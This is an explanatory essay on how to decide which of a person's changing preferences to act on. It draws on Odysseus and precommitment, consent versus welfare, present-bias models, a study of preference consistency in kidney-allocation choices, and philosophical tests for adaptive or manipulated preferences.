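# Which of a person's preferences to act on when they change over time

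## Earlier, present and later wishes: what is in dispute

People's wishes change over a lifetime, and sometimes within an hour. When a person wants one thing at one time and the opposite at another, no course of action satisfies both wishes. This is a practical problem for anyone who has to act on them, such as a doctor, a relative or the person's own earlier self. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have worked on parts of the problem for decades, but the standard example is far older.

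### Odysseus at the mast

In book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Odysseus about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew should tie him to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they should add more rope. Odysseus passes these instructions on. When he hears the song, he longs to listen and signals for the men to untie him, but two of them tighten the ropes. The crew release him once the ship is out of earshot.

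Most readers think Odysseus's crew was right to follow his earlier order, but it is less obvious why. Both orders came from the same man, and the first did not take priority just because it came first, since a captain's latest order ordinarily replaces his earlier one. If Odysseus had said at dawn to steer north and then, on sighting a reef at noon, to steer south, a crew that kept north out of loyalty to the dawn order would have wrecked the ship.

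There are better reasons for obeying it. The first order is about the second: it describes the later plea in advance and tells the crew what to do when the plea comes. Odysseus gave it knowing from Circe what the song does, and before the song could work on him. It also runs out by itself, since the ropes come off when the singing fades, and disobeying it would probably have killed him. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, uses that word for interference with someone's liberty that appeals only to the person's own good. A course page, UNC Greensboro's *Vice, Crime, and American Law*, presents the Odysseus story as Dworkin's strong case for justified paternalism: the crew know what Odysseus wants, and they apply it against the enchantment he feared. (The case is not quite pure, because the crew were also saving themselves from a captain who might have ordered them to stop.)

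There is still some case for untying Odysseus when he asks from the mast. Dworkin quotes a passage in which John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century opponent of paternalism, limits his own rule that people are the best judges of their interests. Mill thought the rule fails when someone tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them at a distant time. A person's judgment deserves deference when it rests on "actual, and especially on present, personal experience". By that standard, the bound Odysseus has a claim that his earlier self lacks, because he has heard the song and his earlier self had only Circe's account of it. Mill's objection has little force against the crew, mainly because the binding is so short, but it would be serious if the same order lasted twenty years.

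### Three standpoints, and three who may have to decide

The story involves three standpoints in time. Odysseus has an earlier wish, formed before the song, a momentary preference at the moment of action, and a later view once the song is over. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes an everyday case with the same three standpoints. At 1pm, someone who has worked all morning would like to spend five minutes on social media. They would rather skip it than lose half an hour, but they know that once they log on they will want the half hour. By 1:31pm they have logged off and their original preferences have returned.

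Odysseus fits this pattern if one counts a third option that Circe left open to him, which was to plug his own ears too.

| Standpoint | Odysseus | Pettigrew's phone user |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Hear the song and sail on; failing that, hear nothing; worst, stay with the Sirens | Five minutes; failing that, none; worst, thirty |
| Momentary | Stay with the Sirens | Thirty minutes; failing that, five; worst, none |
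| Later | As before the song (Homer reports no regret) | As at 1pm |

In both columns the earlier and later standpoints agree, and only the momentary preference differs. Pettigrew suspects that people side so readily with the earlier wish in cases of temptation because the change is brief, lasting only while the person is in a particular situation. He contrasts this with a person who now prefers their friends and volunteer work to raising a child, but who would prefer parenthood if they adopted one. That change would last, so the earlier and later standpoints disagree, and neither preference comes from a temporary influence like the song.

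It also matters who has to decide, because a person who foresees the change can plan around it. Pettigrew's phone user can decline to log on, which secures the second-best outcome. Or, at 12:59pm, they can install an app that ends the session after five minutes, which secures the best outcome minus whatever the app costs. Installing the app and asking for the ropes are both precommitments, acts by which people restrict their own later choices because they expect to choose differently.

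Someone acting for the person has a harder job. The crew had two conflicting instructions from the same man and had to answer to him for whichever one they disobeyed. Psychiatric staff are in much the same position when a patient has written a self-binding directive, a document asking for treatment during a future crisis even if the patient refuses it then.

The third possible decider is a system that serves the person. The time-limiting app is a very simple example, which only carries out the 12:59 instruction. It cannot distinguish a user who lingers out of habit from one whose friend has just written in distress, whereas a sailor at the oars could have noticed if the ship were sinking. Whoever builds such a system has to decide in advance which standpoint it will serve and when it should make exceptions.

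According to Pettigrew, whether a precommitment takes away some of a person's autonomy, their authority over their own life, depends on whether that autonomy belongs to the self at each time or to the whole person across time. If it belongs to the self at each time, the app deprives the 1:05pm user of the option that user would have picked. If it belongs to the whole person, installing the app is one way of running one's own life. Pettigrew does not settle the matter, and much of the disagreement about earlier instructions depends on the same question.

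### Permission and benefit

A person's wish can serve as consent, which makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong them. It can also be evidence about their welfare, meaning what is good for them. People often fail to distinguish these roles, because in ordinary life we mostly agree to things that suit us.

*Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) begins with a case in which someone desperate to catch a flight asks to borrow your car, and you agree. You thereby waive your right that they leave the car alone, which releases them from their duty to do so. Philosophers call the result *pro tanto* permission, meaning that one objection to the act is gone but others may remain. For example, the trip might be unimportant, and a few days without a car might seriously inconvenience your family. Your agreement settles whether the borrower wrongs you by taking the car without permission,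 but not whether the loan is good for you or anyone else.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a neighbour takes the same car to a garage, has the failing brakes repaired and returns it before you notice. You are better off, but the neighbour still took your car without asking.

Renzo argues against letting welfare decide both questions, because the power to consent is valuable for giving people control over what others may do to them, and so over the shape of their own lives. That control can matter even when the act itself does not. For example, offering a friend your car can be a sign of friendship whether or not the friend ever drives it. If permission depended on benefit, people would lose this control whenever others thought they were choosing badly.

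Suppose you agree on Monday to lend your friend the car, then say no on Tuesday, before the friend has collected the keys. Tuesday's answer normally determines whether your friend has permission, regardless of which day's wish was wiser. But neither answer determines whether lending the car would be good for you, and by Friday it may be clear that it would have been.

Odysseus is plainly better off tied to the mast than dead, so the difficult question is whether the crew have his permission to hold him. He agreed to the ropes beforehand, but signalling with his eyebrows to be released looks very much like withdrawing that agreement. Anyone who thinks the crew may hold him has to explain why withdrawal fails on the ship when it succeeds in the car case. Holding him for his own good may be justified even without his permission, but then the crew are acting as paternalists and can no longer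 claim simply to be doing as he asked.

### What a preference is, and how others can know it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. This comparison distinguishes preferring from merely wanting. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens' song the whole time, but his ranking of hearing it against getting home changes.

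Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that by a preference economists mean a *total* evaluation, which takes in everything the person regards as relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. Preferring something is therefore different from thinking it better for oneself. His example is Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans regain the Senate but is rightly convinced that the result won't affect her own interests. So even perfect knowledge of a person's preferences would not be enough to know what is good for that person.

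Another dispute is whether preferences are in the mind at all. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), treat them as mental states that help to cause choices. The rival view, long common in economics, is that to speak of preferences is just to describe patterns of behaviour. The mental view works better for this report. Hausman objects that the behavioural view, taken strictly, limits preferences to things the person can actually choose between. Odysseus, while tied up, would then have no preference about leaving his ropes.

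Nobody else has direct access to such a state, so those who act for a person rely on two kinds of evidence. One is expressed preference, which is what the person says or signals that they want at a given time. Odysseus expresses one preference when he gives the order and another when he moves his eyebrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that what people say can be read as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind, or as one more piece of behaviour. If it is read as behaviour, it may reflect other preferences, such as a wish for privacy or status, which helps explain why sincere-sounding answers can be false.

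A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from a person's choices. On the simplest rule, someone who picks X when Y was also available ranks X at least as high as Y. Odysseus chose to be tied up with ropes rather than plug his ears with wax, so he apparently preferred hearing the Sirens' song to not hearing it. But this inference works only if he expected the ropes to hold. Hausman insists that, in general, we cannot infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs. A person may choose the option they like less because they wrongly think the one they prefer is unavailable.

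The encyclopedia also gives an example of a choice that is misleading because it was made out of politeness. A dinner guest named Erna declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, though she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. A host who concluded that she would rather have nothing than an apple would be wrong about her tastes.

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) draw a slightly different distinction. Revealed preferences are the tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions, while "normative" preferences represent the person's actual interests. They expect five conditions to widen the gap between the two, including choice over time, complexity and limited personal experience. The last two are common when people decide about a future they have not yet lived through.

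### The candidate answers

Five main answers compete.

- Follow the present wish, and do what the person wants at the moment of action.
- Follow the earlier considered wish, the one they formed while calm and aware of what was coming.
- Follow the later verdict, and do what they will approve of afterwards.
- Follow a weighted sum, in which each of the person's past, present and future selves has some share in the decision.
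- Follow the idealised self, and do what the person would want if they were fully informed and reasoning without error.

Of these answers, only acting on the present wish would free Odysseus. Acting on his earlier wish would keep him tied to the mast, and so, it seems, would acting on his later verdict or on what his idealised self would want. A weighted sum would also keep him tied, unless it gave extraordinary weight to the minutes of the song. The story is persuasive because nearly all the answers agree, which also makes it a poor test of which one is right.

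Pettigrew's adoption case tests them better. The person's present wish and their earlier considered wish both count against adopting. Their later wish supports whichever choice they make, because they will approve of adopting if they adopt, and if they do not, their preferences will presumably stay the same and they will approve of that too. The weighted sum depends on the weights, and it is unclear whether the idealised self should reason from the values of the childless person or those of the parent.

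A decision-maker should first ask whether the preference has changed at all, because a person who has learned a new fact may want the same thing by different means. If it has changed, the decision-maker needs to know how, and whether pressure or manipulation produced the new wish. The next questions are how much authority an earlier instruction has against a present refusal, and what approval after the event can justify. Illness can make it doubtful whether the person who gave the instruction and the person who now refuses it are the same in the sense that matters. If a conflict remains, the decision-maker can weigh the person's preferences across their whole life or ask what the person would want if better informed. Both methods require knowing what the person values, which others must often infer from the person's choices. That inference is much less reliable when whoever makes it can also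 change what the person wants.

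## Deciding whether a preference has really changed

Suppose your father tells you in March that he wants to give up his house and move to a flat near you. In April, the night before the removal van comes, he says he would rather stay. If you are handling the move, whether you should cancel the van depends partly on why his answer changed.

If a man who had decided to move house says the night before that he wants to stay, there are at least five possible explanations. He may be so evenly torn that his answer varies from day to day for no particular reason. He may have learned something, such as that the new landlord does not allow dogs. His back may hurt so badly that he cannot face the boxes. The upheaval may have seemed bearable a month ago but unbearable now that it is close. Or he may have come to care more about his garden and his neighbours. Only in the last case have his values changed,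 although he might use the same words in all five.

### A procedure for telling them apart

The cheapest checks come first.

1. Ask again, with the options in a different order, while nothing else has changed. If his answers go back and forth, the variation is noise, and he probably has no firm preference. Go by the answer he gives most often, or let cost and convenience decide.
2. Ask what he has learned since March, and whether he would have refused in March had he known it. If so, he wants what he always wanted, and you should act on the new answer once you have checked the fact. If the landlord does allow dogs, tell him that before you cancel anything.
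3. Relieve the pain, or wait for it to pass, and ask again with the van still due the next morning. If he now wants to go, a passing state caused the refusal. Until you can ask, avoid doing anything irreversible.
4. If he is well and still refuses, ask whether he would agree to move in a month's time. A yes suggests that he is reacting to how near the move is. Postponing it will probably bring the same refusal next month, so you have to choose which wish to serve or find a way to make the day itself easier.
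5. If he refuses for any date, in any mood and with all the facts, and goes on refusing for months, he probably values different things now. The wish he expressed in March is then out of date as a guide to what he wants. Whether it could still bind him as an instruction is a separate question.

The second check relies on the difference between choices and preferences. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) counts preferences as consistent if what a person wants on the day matches what they wanted beforehand for those circumstances. Someone who plans to exercise, twists an ankle and stays at home has made a different choice, but they may have thought all along that an injured person should rest. It is therefore worth asking your father in March what he would want if his back were bad on the day.

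The same example shows why a temporary state is not always a reason to ignore what someone says. The pain makes moving tomorrow worse for him, even if he will be glad of the flat by summer. If his back hurts most weeks, he is also choosing for a life that includes the pain, so waiting for a good day to ask him would give you a misleading answer.

How strongly a person speaks is not much help in deciding whether a preference has really changed, because people can drop an intense desire within a day and hold a mild preference for decades.

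### Plans that reverse as the date comes near

Since the 1950s, economists have studied reversals in which only the date changes. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a person who chooses the plan that looks best today for spreading a fixed stock of consumption over time. He asked whether the person would keep to that plan if they were free to reconsider it later. He concluded that they generally would not, even if they had correctly foreseen their future desires and means.

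The trouble comes from discounting, or giving less weight to satisfactions that are further off. In Strotz's model, a person at time τ maximises the sum, over all dates t, of λ(t − τ) × u(t), where u(t) is the satisfaction at date t and λ is a weight that depends on how far t is from the present. As τ moves forward, future dates get closer and their weights change. A weight that depended only on the calendar date would not cause this problem. Strotz gives the example of champagne on his birthday, which may matter more to him than champagne on another day, but by an amount that stays the same as the birthday approaches.

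Strotz proved that a person will confirm the original plan at every later date only if the weight they give to future satisfaction falls by the same proportion with each period of delay. The importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. He suspected that most people are born with weights that fall steeply at first and then level off, though his evidence was casual, such as the US Army attracting volunteers by offering a furlough that began on the day they enlisted. People who do not notice this pattern in themselves keep making plans and breaking them. Those who do notice can commit themselves in advance, or they can choose the best plan among those they will carry out.

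The usual modern version is the present-bias model, which Phelps and Pollak first used in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the interests of the next. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to one person's saving over time. A person's total utility, seen from now, is

u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is satisfaction now, u₁ is satisfaction one period later, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which applies once for every period of delay. The factor β applies only once, to everything that is not happening now.

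A person with a present-bias factor β of 0.6 and no other discounting (δ = 1) can have 100 on one day or 150 a week later. A month ahead, both rewards are in the future and shrink to 60%, so they count as 60 and 90, and the person plans to wait. On the day, the 100 is immediate and counts in full, while the 150 still counts as 90, so the person takes the 100. The table compares this person with one who is equally impatient on the day but multiplies a reward's value by 0.6 for *every* week of delay.

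| Person | When they choose | 100 sooner | 150 a week later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias of 0.6 | A month ahead | 60 | 90 | Wait |
| Present bias of 0.6 | On the day | 100 | 90 | Take the 100 |
| 0.6 for every week | Four weeks ahead | 13 | 12 | Take the 100 |
| 0.6 for every week | On the day | 100 | 90 | Take the 100 |

The second person is very impatient but always chooses the sooner reward, so a helper has no reversal to explain. The first person's reversal also depends on the size of the rewards. With a factor of 0.7, the 150 would count as 105 on the day, and the person would wait.

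These numbers stand for enjoyment, so the model can mislead if applied directly to money. Someone who can borrow against next week's payment can spend today without accepting a smaller payment now. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) note that present bias can even lead people to take money later, for instance because they know they would spend it if they had it sooner.

The model also covers unpleasant tasks, which Ericson and Laibson illustrate with exercise and napping. Suppose the upheaval on the day of the move is worth −8 to your father and the later benefits are worth 10. A month ahead, the same factor of 0.6 applies to both, so moving is worth 0.6 × (10 − 8), or 1.2, and he agrees to it. On the morning of the move, the upheaval counts in full and the benefits count as 6, so moving is worth 6 − 8, or −2.

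Strictly, then, a present-biased father would change his mind only when the upheaval is immediate. In the older hyperbolic model from psychology, as Cheung (2024) explains, impatience increases gradually as rewards approach, so the switch comes some time before the sooner reward arrives. For example, if a reward D weeks away has a weight of 1/(1 + D), then 100 in one week and 150 in two weeks are each worth 50, and from that point on the person prefers the 100. Anyone who wants to know what the person prefers when both rewards are still far off has to ask before then.

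It is harder to show that real people reverse for this reason. *Time Preferences*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, reports that 60% of thirsty subjects chose juice now over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30% chose the smaller amount. Ordinary changes of taste ought to go in both directions, but these subjects leaned heavily towards the immediate drink.

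But when researchers ask people once in advance and again on the day, a tendency to switch in one direction is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because people may learn something in between. For example, everyone in an office might order lunch a week ahead, each knowing there is a 70% chance that on the day they will prefer a burger by 1 point, and a 30% chance that they will feel queasy and prefer a salad by 5. The salad is better on average by 0.8 points, so everyone orders it, and on the day 70% of them wish they had a burger, even though none of them is inconsistent. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that for a broad class of preferences, revised choices rule out consistency only if the later ranking of two options is *always* the reverse of the earlier one. Such complete reversals are rare, but they add that researchers can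 detect inconsistency where people can put a price on the options.

Not everyone reverses their preferences as time passes. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, designed a sequence of experiments to separate inconsistency over time from other departures from the standard model, and at least half of his subjects were time consistent. When someone does reverse, present bias is only one possible explanation. Ericson and Laibson point out that taking the earlier reward is sensible if the later one may never arrive. A person who reverses for that reason needs a reliable promise of the later reward. Others may misjudge long stretches of time, and showing them the mistake may be enough.

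Even if we were sure that someone was present-biased, we would not know which of their wishes to act on. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias" presumes that the immediate choice is a mistake. Strotz thought that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", so the question of what the person wants has no single answer. As a working rule, he still suggested trusting people's choices among future dates as long as none of those dates is close. He was thinking of savings plans that begin a couple of years later, but the rule would also favour what your father said in March over what he says with the van on its way.

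### How often answers change by themselves

People's answers also vary when no reward is getting closer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Moral Change or Noise*, using a moral question that most participants probably had no personal stake in. They showed members of the public pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

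Each session contained 60 comparisons, and participants could complete up to five sessions. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the features and the two patients in shuffled order so that participants would not recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, participants changed their answer to the same scenario about 6 to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly divided. People who relied on more features were also less consistent, as were people who took longer to answer, though to a smaller extent. This looks more like people finding close choices hard than like carelessness. A single answer to a hard question is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants.

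The 6 to 20% includes changes between two answers in the same session, which lasted about 22 minutes on average, so it does not measure how far people's preferences drifted over time. To look for drift, Keswani and colleagues used each session's answers to estimate how much weight a person gave to each feature, then checked whether the estimates from different sessions predicted the same choices. Agreement was lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

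They also split the participants at the median on both measures into four groups. The 147 people whose answers and estimated weights were both steady tended to simplify, relying more and more on the features that mattered most to them. So did the 49 whose answers were steady but whose estimated weights shifted. Another 55 gave unsteady answers but kept using much the same wide range of features. The remaining 153 were unsteady on both measures, and the importance they gave to different features changed considerably between sessions. They also answered faster than the 55, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that some of their variation may be random.

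That suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The measure of shifting weights adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall. If someone answers erratically, the weights estimated from 60 answers may also differ each time even though the person's values haven't changed.

A shift to using fewer features can also have two explanations. If people were tired, their earlier, more careful answers are the better guide, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, the later answers are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell which happened, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons. This matters for their goal of training AI systems on human judgments. One type of model, trained separately on each participant's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 unsteady people than for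 the 147 steady ones.

The study was too short to show a lasting change in values. The sessions spanned up to two weeks, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days on average. Someone who gave more weight to dependent children in the final session might have gone back to their old view a month later. The study was also not designed around events that often change what people care about, such as a serious illness or the birth of a child, and few participants would have had one in that time. To find lasting change, researchers would need to retest people over months or years and check that the new pattern held throughout.

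### Changed beliefs and changed values

Even a reversal that lasts for years may not be a change in values. Your father may refuse to move to the flat near you because he now believes that you will soon leave town. Philosophers who study preference change call a preference *derived* if it rests on another preference together with a belief, and *fundamental* if it rests on no other preference. Your father's wish for the flat derives from his wish to be near you, so if he believes you are leaving, he can stop wanting the flat and still want to be near you.

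Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory represents beliefs and values separately, with beliefs as probabilities and values as the utilities of possible outcomes. The value of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that staying in the house is worth 0 to your father. Moving is worth 20 if you remain in town and −10 if you leave, and in March he thinks there is an 80% chance that you will remain. Moving is then worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−10) = 14, so he wants to move.

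By April, he might think there is only a 20% chance that you will stay, which makes moving worth −4. Or he might still think the chance is 80% but value being near you at only 2, which makes moving worth −0.4. He refuses in both cases, so an onlooker who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether he changed his estimate of the chance or the value he places on being near you. To find out, the onlooker can ask whether he would come if you were certain to stay.

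Some theorists doubt that fundamental preferences change at all. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable and that economists can explain apparent changes in other ways. People who stop wearing last decade's jackets, for instance, may have wanted social distinction all along, and those jackets no longer provide it. Stigler and Becker explained heroin addiction similarly, supposing that users always want euphoria and that past use makes it harder to produce.

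One reply is that heroin acts directly on the brain, so if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if none changed. In another reply, the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List accept that a theorist can always redescribe the options finely enough to make a change of taste look like learning. But the theorist then has to assume that people have beliefs about a huge number of options, which is hard to believe of a real mind. The dispute is mostly about which explanation is simpler, so the answer may differ for jackets and heroin.

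Philosophers also disagree about whether any preference is fundamental. Richard Bradley points out that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. But a preference can disappear under some circumstances without being derived from anything else, and people do seem to reach a point where they just like one thing more than another.

New information can also change fundamental preferences directly. Suppose a sociable man learns that his brother has died, and afterwards he no longer enjoys company. His brother's death is not a *reason* to think less of his friends. The second check in the procedure would therefore give the wrong result if it tested only whether he had learned something. It also has to test whether his earlier self, given the same fact, would have seen it as a reason to stay at home.

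Shifts in attention make it even harder to tell whether a preference has really changed. In a model by Dietrich and List, each person ranks combinations of properties, but only some properties motivate them at a given time. Your father might rank nearness to you above a garden, and a garden above neither, but still refuse the flat near you on an evening when he is thinking only about the garden at the house. His preference between the house and the flat has reversed, although his beliefs and underlying ranking are the same. The participants who simplified in the kidney study may similarly have left out features they would still have called relevant if asked. You can remind your father of what he has left out and see whether his answer changes.

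A real change in one preference need not change many others. In Sven Ove Hansson's formal models, when one preference changes, the rest should change only as much as consistency requires. If your father really now prefers his garden to the flat, that is no reason to suppose he has stopped wanting to see you.

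## Preferences shaped by pressure or manipulation

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and walks off saying they are sour anyway. Suppose he means it, and still means it months later. His new preference is sincere and lasting, but someone who can reach the grapes may still wonder whether to offer him any.

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) used the fable of the fox and the grapes to argue against the utilitarian idea that a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. If only the fox's present wants count, he loses nothing by getting no grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he was sure he would get none, so it is hard to use his preference to justify leaving him out. Elster called such preferences *adaptive* because people form them by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Much of the later debate concerns people whose options are unjust as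 well as limited.

### What adaptation is, and what only looks like it

In *Self-Management* (2021), Bovens points out that versions of the fable of the fox and the grapes differ over what changes in the fox. In one nineteenth-century version, he loses his taste for grapes. In Phaedrus's Roman version, he still likes ripe grapes but persuades himself that these are unripe. La Fontaine's fox decides that the grapes are food for low-lives. Bovens calls this a shift of frame, because the fox now sees the same fruit in a different light. A smoker who finds the shop shut and says that smoking is unhealthy anyway also shifts frames. Such a shift needn't involve self-deception, since smoking is unhealthy and the smoker knew it all along.

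If the fox is wrong about how ripe the grapes are, you can correct him by letting him taste one. But if he has lost his taste for them, there is no mistake to correct, and any objection to his preference has to be about how he came to have it.

Some other changes look like adaptation from the outside. A fox who once fell ill from eating grapes refuses them because of what he learned about them. A resigned fox still wants the grapes but has given up jumping. A fox might also realise that he will never reach the vine and deliberately cultivate a taste for blackberries. Elster called this last process character planning and did not think it threatened autonomy the way adaptation does.

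Giving these foxes a ladder to the grapes would help to tell them apart. The resigned fox would climb it at once, and the fox who fell ill would not. An adapted fox is harder to predict. Bovens describes a friend who flew from New York to Boston for work and was glad that her company didn't make her take the train. Then the company began requiring the train, and a year later she said she found it quite nice. If the company let her fly again, she might go back to flying, or she might now prefer to work on the train. Someone who takes up a newly opened option was therefore probably resigned or adapted, but turning it down doesn't rule out adaptation, because the new preference may have become lasting.

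Adaptation is harder to separate from character planning, because both start from the belief that an option is closed. Elster observed that adaptation usually makes people think less of what they can't have, often more than they need to, while character planning makes them think better of what they can have. Bovens suggested that a character planner revises the reasons behind a ranking, whereas the fox in the sour-grapes fable changes his mind about those grapes without rethinking what makes fruit good. Elster also said that adaptation happens without the person being aware of it. Colburn (2011) objects in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that people rarely form a desire for food or sleep consciously either, and that this doesn't make eating and sleeping a threat to autonomy.

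Colburn himself argues that adaptation involves *covert* influence, which can explain a person's preference only while it stays hidden from them. He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. The audience start to want ice cream and think this is because it is delicious. If they find out about the adverts, they may come up with other reasons for wanting it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the adverts no longer explain a sincere preference by themselves. Similarly, the fox cannot go on thinking the grapes are sour while accepting that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. A character planner, by contrast, can say exactly why he changed.

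Adaptation can still be sensible. Bovens worries about people who cope too well, such as a badly underpaid employee who develops simple tastes instead of asking for a raise. But he thinks adjusting to a situation may be the best protection against depression if no amount of courage would change it. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and uses the person's own appraisal of them to tell the good from the bad. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, denies that adaptation explains why the troubling cases are troubling. If he is right, anyone who wants to give such a preference less weight needs a reason other than adaptation.

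### Four tests on one case

Ellen's parents raised her to defer to them and, later, to a husband. At fifteen she wanted to train as a bookkeeper. Her parents explained why they valued a life at home, praised her when she gave way and stopped speaking to her for days when she didn't. They also told her that office work makes women ill, which they knew was false. Ellen is now thirty-five, and her husband's salary goes into an account that only he can use. When a local college offers her a paid traineeship, she says she doesn't want paid work, and she is sincere.

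An adviser at the college has to decide how much weight to give her answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes excessive deference and adaptation to oppressive conditions as standard hard cases for theories of autonomy. Philosophers have proposed at least four tests that the adviser could use.

The endorsement test comes from Harry Frankfurt's work in the 1970s, and Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view. People have preferences about their own preferences. An addict who craves a drug may wish he didn't, in which case the craving is not fully his own. The adviser would ask Ellen whether she is content to be someone who doesn't want paid work. She says she would be ashamed to be a woman who wanted a career. Since she endorses her preference, it counts in full under this test, and the adviser doesn't need to know about her childhood.

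In 1991, John Christman proposed a history test, under which a desire is a person's own only if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to that process. In later work, he asked whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history, without distortion from influences such as fear or self-deception. To apply this later version, the adviser would have to tell Ellen that her parents lied about office work and give her time to think about it. Her preference would pass if she still loved her life at home, even if she were angry about the lie. It would fail if she no longer recognised the wish to stay at home as her own. Ellen may not know beforehand how she will react.

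Alfred Mele's test for a changed preference is whether the process that produced it bypassed the person's capacity to judge and revise their own values. De Marco and Cyr discuss two of his characters, Chuck and Sally, in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was young, he worked to get rid of his qualms about torturing animals. Sally is a gentle woman until manipulators give her values like Chuck's overnight. Chuck helped to make himself cruel, but Sally had no chance to consider her new values before she had them.

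Ellen's upbringing is a less clear case than Sally's. When her parents gave reasons she could think over, they engaged her judgment. Their silences worked mainly by frightening her, and their lie gave her false information to reason from. Her age also matters, because at fifteen she had some settled views for them to get around, but at five she had hardly any.

The flourishing test depends more on what the preference is for. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She lists things that are central to a good human life, and accepts that many women have not wanted some of them for themselves. She wants people to have these opportunities whether or not they use them, so a woman who has a real chance to work but stays at home need not be missing anything on the list.

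Serene Khader proposed a related test for what she calls inappropriately adaptive preferences. These conflict with basic flourishing and form in conditions that are bad for it, and people might well give them up if they could examine them in better conditions. Ellen could not support herself for a week without her husband's agreement, and turning down paid work keeps her in that position. If she had savings and a joint account, her preference might pass this test even with the same childhood.

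| Test | What the adviser has to find out | Ellen's wish to avoid paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Whether she wants to have this preference | Counts in full |
| History (Christman) | Whether she would disown it if she knew how it arose | Unclear until she learns about the lie |
| Bypassing (Mele) | Whether it got around her ability to judge and revise it | Partly suspect, because of the lie and the silences |
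| Flourishing (Nussbaum, Khader) | Whether it leaves her without something basic | Suspect while she has no money of her own |

Suppose Ellen has a cousin whose parents used the same lies and silences to push her into becoming a lawyer. The cousin is proud of her career and earns her own money. The endorsement, history and bypassing tests give the same result for both women if they react to the truth in the same way. Only the flourishing test gives different results, so someone who is worried about Ellen but not about the lawyer is probably relying on it, even if they cite Ellen's childhood as the reason.

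### Whether the endorsement is her own

The obvious objection to the endorsement test is that Ellen's parents may have produced her approval along with her preference. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. Her wish to be obedient prevails under the endorsement test, although her reluctance to do the dishes seems more like her own view. Pettigrew also asks why people who disapprove of their own preferences should change the preferences rather than the disapproval. He adds that preferences and approval often change together, so checking one against the other may reveal nothing. For example, someone who values independence and joins the police may gradually become more conformist and come to approve of that too.

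In reply, Dworkin requires the person's reflection itself to be independent, which rules out influences such as hypnosis and subliminal messages. Colburn thinks the common feature of these influences is that they are covert. Requiring independence improves the endorsement test, but the adviser now has to look into Ellen's past after all. A test for covert influence also misses some cases of heavy pressure. Ellen might say cheerfully, "I want this because my parents brought me up to want it." She would then know about her parents' influence, but it would have been just as strong. Colburn claims only that covert influence undermines independence, and he leaves open whether a preference free of it is always independent.

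The history test has a similar problem, because parents who teach a child to defer may also teach her to be grateful for that upbringing. Christman's requirement that reflection be free of distortion helps only if we can recognise lifelong distortion. The adviser could make sure that Ellen has several weeks away from her husband to think, and that she meets women who chose differently. This is worth doing, but Ellen would still judge her upbringing by the values it gave her.

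### Causes that nobody chose

Ellen did not choose her upbringing, but neither did a woman whose parents raised her to admire careers. If a preference counted for less whenever it had causes outside a person's control, the adviser would have to discount every preference, including that woman's wish to work.

Colburn replies that nobody who cares about independence should take it to mean freedom from all influence. A committed harpist may have had a musical family, but "I want to fulfil an ambition I've had for years" can still be a true explanation of why they practise. But when someone has joined a cult after being brainwashed, their rapturous account of seeing the light is not part of the real explanation of why they joined.

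A defender of the bypassing test can add that the verdict should depend on whether the process overrode abilities the person already had, and whether they can now revise the result. Sally had settled values and good judgment before the manipulators arrived. A small child doesn't have these yet, so even good parents can't avoid using some unreasoned influence.

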